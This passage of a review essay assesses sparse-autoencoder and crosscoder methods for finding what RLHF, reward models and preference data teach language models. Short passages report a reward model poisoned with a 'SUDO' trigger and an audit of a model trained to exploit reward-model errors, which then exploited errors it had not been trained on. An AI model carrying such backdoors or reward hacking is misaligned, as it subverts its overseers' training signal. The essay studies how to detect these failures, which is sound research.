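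The average feature is also a poor standard of comparison. GPT-4 could only label features with a close match in both dictionaries, and these may be active more often than others in any text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that makes this plausible. They trained four modern kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. If the features that two autoencoders both find are also the common ones, the matched features would beat the average regardless of GPT-4's labels. A fairer comparison would be between matched features that GPT-4 called relevant and those it called irrelevant.

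### Switching the features off

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's behavior. They set the strength of every feature labeled relevant to zero, a procedure called zero-ablation, and measured the average reward over 1,000 completions again. The last column below expresses the lost reward as a share of what the model had gained from RLHF:

| Model | Reward before ablation | Reward after ablation | Share of RLHF gain lost |
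|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.07 | 1.96 | 6% |
| Pythia-160m | 1.95 | 1.69 | 12% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0% |

Marks et al. report "consistent or worse performance" in all cases after switching off the features that GPT-4 labeled relevant. Performance did not change in GPT-Neo-125m, and the two Pythia models kept most of what RLHF had added.

A small loss does not refute the method. The ablated features came from a sample of 150, which is at most 6% of the features in Pythia-70m's five dictionaries and 4% in Pythia-160m's. Losing 12% of the gain by removing so few features could be impressive. The model may also store the same information in several places, so that other features make up for the missing ones. Whether 12% is a lot depends on how much of the gain is lost when other features are removed, which the paper does not report.

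The experiment lacks a control that ablates an equal number of randomly chosen features that are active about as often and as strongly as the relevant ones. Removing almost anything from a network this small can make its writing worse, and worse writing may contain fewer positive words. If ablating random features reduced Pythia-160m's gain by 2%, the relevant features would clearly matter more, but if it reduced the gain by 12%, the features chosen using GPT-4's labels would matter no more than random ones. Ablating the relevant features in the base model would also help, since an equal drop there would suggest that they handled sentiment before any fine-tuning.

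Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, included a control of this kind. They used the weights of two much larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict which word each feature promotes. They then switched off 100 such features per layer and measured the change in the predicted word's score. They paired each feature with a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a matching norm, but had no coherent set of associated words. The features with predicted words had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Their median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. General damage to the model is not a plausible explanation for a gap that wide.

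The smaller losses in Marks et al. are hard to interpret because the paper gives no measure of how much the reward varies between completions. If the standard deviation is 1, Pythia-70m's drop of 0.11 is about two and a half times its standard error, but if it is 2, the drop is only slightly larger than the standard error and could easily be noise. Pythia-160m's drop of 0.26 would be hard to attribute to noise in either case.

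The paper doesn't explain how the ablated activations were put back into the model. The rewards before ablation come from the ordinary fine-tuned models, without an autoencoder. If the ablation replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus the ablated features, reconstruction errors could have caused some of the drop in reward. Subtracting only the ablated features from the original activations would avoid this problem. The reward of GPT-Neo-125m didn't change, which suggests that reconstruction errors did little harm in that model, at least.

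### Merged features and missing mechanisms

Besides learning features that the model doesn't have, autoencoders can combine several of the model's features into one, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty on feature strengths encourages this. Suppose a model represents "film" and "negative opinion" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and a text activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. An autoencoder with a single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is only about 1.41. If the two concepts always occur together, merging them doesn't reduce accuracy.

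These two concepts nearly always occur together in film reviews, and Marks and colleagues say in the February 2024 version that they trained most of the autoencoders on IMDb reviews. Their warning about skewed descriptions may therefore apply to the features too. The description "negative opinions about films" could accurately describe what the autoencoder learned without matching any single thing in the language model. Training the autoencoders on varied text would address both problems.

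The other limitation Marks et al. state is that their method can indicate which features are active when a probe predicts positive feedback, but not how those features influence one another or lead the model to write a more positive review. They suggest studying circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out a computation.

### Convincing descriptions of random networks

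Since 2025, several groups have tested whether sensible descriptions of features are evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights, which had learned nothing from text. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the descriptions by how well they could be used to tell which tokens activated each feature. In many settings, descriptions of features from the randomized models scored about as well as those from the trained models.

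Features from a random network can be very easy to describe, seemingly because many of them respond to a single word. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "tasks" or "small". Only the trained models had features that responded to a growing variety of words in later layers and still fit their descriptions.

This is less damaging for Marks et al. than it might appear, because Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random networks at the size of Pythia-70m. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed in larger models. A more worrying result comes from Pythia-1b, where they trained autoencoders with only twice as many features as dimensions, the same ratio as the larger autoencoders of Marks et al., and allowed only four features to be active at once. These reconstructed the activations noticeably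 worse than the standard autoencoders, but their descriptions scored about the same, so high scores don't show that an autoencoder is good.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their feature descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They did about as well as fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of whether changing features could alter one fact in a model's output without affecting others. One of their features was described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". GPT-4 would very likely have labeled it relevant to a task that rewards positive sentiment.

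Korznikov et al. present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and they don't conclude that the autoencoders are useless. The matching step in Marks et al. should also keep most features that stay near their random starting points from ranking highly, because they would rarely point in the same direction in two separately trained autoencoders. But matching wouldn't filter out the single-word features that Heap et al. found, because these come from the input text and both autoencoders would learn them.

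Another difficulty is that GPT-4 describes a feature from the texts that activate it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAEVerbalizer* that explanations inferred from observed behavior are superficial. They instead insert a feature's direction into a language model and train that model's later layers to describe it. Liu and Deng similarly argue that descriptions based on activating texts are correlational and don't show what would change if the feature were switched off.

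The reward in RLHF depends on what the model writes, so a study of RLHF needs to know how a feature affects the output. A feature that is active after harsh criticism could make the next words more negative, or it could steer the review back toward praise. GPT-4 would describe the feature the same way in either case. Liu and Deng's method could distinguish the two. It multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token, to estimate which words the feature makes more likely. Applying it to the features that GPT-4 called relevant, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether they had come to favor words with high VADER scores.

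## What sparse autoencoders have shown in reward models, preference data and other fine-tuned models

Marks and colleagues looked for traces of feedback inside the fine-tuned language model. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study the reward model, the preference data, and the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base. Each of these approaches can reveal a different step at which information about what people want is lost before the language model learns it.

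### Reward models

Features are easier to test in a reward model than in the language models that Marks et al. studied, because researchers can switch a feature off and see how the score of the same text changes.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, did this with features for formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text, and then remove the markup without changing the words. They ran both versions through six reward models with eight billion parameters each, and looked for the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with the markup. Then they set those features to zero and tested the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right answers with wrong ones. In its Easy pairs the right answer has the better formatting, in its Hard pairs the wrong answer does, and in its Normal pairs both have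 the same. Averaged over the six models, the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher was:

| Reward models | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten formatting features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Formatting direction subtracted from raw activations | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

The unmodified models got fewer than half of the Hard pairs right, so formatting often outweighed correctness. Switching the features off raised accuracy on the Hard pairs and lowered it on the Easy ones, as expected if this removes a shortcut. The Normal pairs provide a control that Marks et al. lacked. Accuracy on them fell by only about a percentage point, whereas general damage to the models would have lowered it more.

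The last row of the table is less convincing. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the activations, found that accuracy dropped sharply, and concluded that effective debiasing requires an autoencoder. But in two of the six models, the subtraction seems to have been too large. Their accuracy fell to about 20% on Easy pairs and rose to about 81% on Hard ones, so they now scored plain text higher. A smaller subtraction might have worked much better.

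*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also compares autoencoder features with raw activations. It examines four reward models with four to eight billion parameters, looking for changes to a pair of answers that reverse a model's preference without changing which answer is better. In one test, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most influenced the score until the preference flipped. A small classifier then classified pairs as altered or original. For an eight-billion-parameter model on harmlessness data, its accuracy was 94.6% with autoencoder features and 50.9%, close to chance, with raw activations.

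This is a much better result for autoencoders than the Google DeepMind team got with its probes for harmful intent, but it should be interpreted with some caution. An autoencoder computes its features from the raw activations, so it can't add information that they lack. Both classifiers used averages over all the tokens in a response. Positive and negative values can cancel out when raw activations are averaged, whereas the autoencoder sets negative feature strengths to zero before averaging. A classifier that used the raw activations token by token might close much of the gap.

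The study's clearest causal result comes from a seven-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had poisoned so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reverses its preferences. Suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences on harmlessness data, while the model kept 95.6% of its correct preferences on normal prompts. The same kind of intervention on raw activations restored 0.8%. Suppression worked less well against paraphrases. In the eight-billion-parameter model, it restored 29.5% of the reversed preferences and made 14% of the correct ones incorrect. This may be because a single trigger word activates a few distinctive features, while the effects of a paraphrase are more spread out.

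### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model. They cut a Llama 3 model off halfway up, passed the activations at the last token through a pretrained encoder, and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the feature strengths $z_i$:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are learned from preference pairs. One feature, which GPT-4o described as harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.000877, so at an activation strength of 100 it would lower the reward by about 0.088. Every score can be broken down exactly into contributions like this one, which is impossible with the features of an ordinary reward model. The largest version has 4.3 billion parameters and scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional model with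 7.5 billion, so a reward model can be this transparent without being less accurate.

Zhang et al. also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. The rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose, while the rewards for all other answers barely changed. The formula guarantees that a reward changes wherever the feature is active, so the experiment tests whether the feature is active on the right texts. The test is fairly coarse because the "other answers" include both bad answers to safety prompts and all answers to other prompts, so an increase in the rewards for unsafe answers could have gone unnoticed.

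Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to edit the training data instead. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs and looked for features that were much more active on preferred responses than on rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o gave 32 of these the top rating for relevance to safety. The authors used the 32 features to score how strongly each pair favored safe behavior, flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. These are the benchmark scores for the smaller model:

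| Labels flipped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, chosen by difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features clearly picked out the pairs that teach safety, since flipping those labels hurt safety a lot and did not hurt chat. The opposite experiment, removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores, is weaker evidence. It raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, but flipping 0.5% of labels at random, which should lower the score if it has any effect, also raised it, to 93.2. The gain from removing pairs could therefore be mostly variation between training runs.

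These four studies can show what a reward model has learned from feedback, but not what a language model would learn from that reward model, because none of them trains a language model with it. They also don't establish where a bias came from. A reward model that favors Markdown may have generalized badly, or it may have learned correctly that annotators favor Markdown.

### What annotators reward

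In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the qualities that annotators reward in preference data, without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a separate autoencoder on these differences for each of seven datasets. Each autoencoder had just 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that allowed another model to predict which response had more of the feature. Marks et al. didn't report this check for their own descriptions.

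The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's strength, $\ell$ is the two responses' difference in length, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A positive $\beta$ means that annotators tended to choose responses with the feature, after allowing for any preference for longer answers.

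On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, Markdown-style formatting raises a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, so at least some of the formatting bias in reward models could come from the feedback itself. Refusals have the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers that users had preferred.

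They then flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. The two models' performance on other questions did not clearly differ. The model trained on the original labels did so badly on safety because it had learned what the users rewarded. The method of Marks et al. can't detect this kind of failure, in which the feedback itself is at fault.

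In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind one of the DPO tasks in Marks et al., going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate with annotators by 14 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by just as much. A model trained on this dataset might learn to sound confident as well as to be harmless, and probes that only separate toxic text from harmless text would not detect this.

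The regressions show correlations, which can mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasize sustainability lose 34 points, although most of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left. This is probably because sustainability had little to do with the prompts, but a reward model could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere. Preference data can't show whether it does, or whether a language model would then learn the same bias.

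### Comparing a model with its base

The 2023 comparison by Marks et al. relied on separate autoencoders for the base and fine-tuned models. A crosscoder instead learns a single set of features for both, so differences between autoencoders can't pass for changes in the model. For each text it computes one list of feature strengths $f_j$, and it rebuilds each model's activations from that list with a separate set of directions:

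$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning may not have added a feature even when the feature's direction has a substantial length in the tuned model and zero length in the base model. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse by penalizing each feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, and this penalty creates two kinds of false discovery.

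One source of error is shrinkage. Suppose a feature of strength 1 should have a direction of length 1 in the tuned model but only 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. Including the base direction adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the loss, while leaving it out adds a squared error of only 0.1² = 0.01. The crosscoder therefore sets the direction to zero, and a concept that was weakly present in the base model seems new.

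The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept that both models have into two features that each look unique to one model. This can happen because a shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2, which is the same as the total penalty for two separate features, one for each model.

Minder et al. trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original design found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were false discoveries. A design called BatchTopK largely solved the problem by dropping the sparsity penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, so that splitting a concept in two takes up two places instead of one. Most of its chat-only features were genuine, including ones for refusals, false statements by the user and questions about the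 model's own experiences.

The authors also tested whether these features affect the chat model's predictions. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's usual ones. Near the start of a response, the half of the features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%, which rules out the possibility that any set of features would have done as well. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

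This design can address the question Marks et al. asked, but the experiment doesn't answer it. Google's chat training combined learning from example answers with RLHF, so a chat-only feature can't be attributed to human feedback. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that has become active in new situations.

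Ordinary crosscoders also work less well when fine-tuning changes a model only a little, as it probably did with the word-list reward. Because the changes are small and rare, the crosscoder uses its limited number of features to represent what both models share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) set aside 80% of the features for differences between the models and trained these to predict the change in activations directly. They tested the method on ten models with one to nine billion parameters, each trained to have a known quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. The method found features that strengthened or weakened the quirks. They also tried the same directions in the base models to check whether the behavior was already available there. The method did better than other autoencoder-based methods but only matched simpler methods that don't use autoencoders,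 and none of the ten models had learned its quirk from human preferences.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied a setting closer to RLHF in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about known errors in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. It then began to exploit others that it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Their tools included autoencoders, analysis of the training data and tests of the model's behavior. The audit is therefore evidence that autoencoders can help to expose a learned objective, but it does not show that they are necessary.

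### The nearest follow-up to Marks et al.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiments in Marks et al. The closest thing to an extension is by Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, whose authors include Clement Neo, also an author of the Marks paper. They kept two Gemma 2 chat models frozen and trained a small adapter that could change the models' behavior only by strengthening or weakening autoencoder features in one layer. The training method was SimPO, a relative of DPO. Because everything the adapter learns has to pass through features, the authors could cancel its changes to one category of features and see how much of the training was lost. A lower loss means a better fit to the preferences:

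| Model | Before training | With adapter | Style changes canceled | Alignment changes canceled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 5.12 | 2.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 3.21 | 2.67 |

"Style" covers features for lists, punctuation and the like, while "alignment" covers features such as honesty and safety. Canceling the style changes undid 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. Canceling the alignment changes undid 1% and 6%. These results suggest that preference training can work largely by changing how a model presents its answers. The comparison is an advance over Marks et al., whose ablations had no second category.

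But the adapter may not learn what ordinary fine-tuning learns. The larger model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 76% to zero with the adapter, but was 78% after ordinary SimPO training. Also, the preference labels came from a reward model's ratings. If those ratings favored good formatting, the adapter learned its reward accurately and the mistake was in the reward.

To show that a language model had learned its reward incorrectly, a study would need a known reward, a comparison with the base model, and an intervention on the features that changed. Marks et al. had the known reward, while Minder et al. and Kassem et al. had the comparison and the intervention, and their methods would work on the models that Marks et al. trained. Training a crosscoder on Pythia-160m before and after fine-tuning on the word list, then ablating the changed features and random ones for comparison,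 would be a small experiment by current standards.
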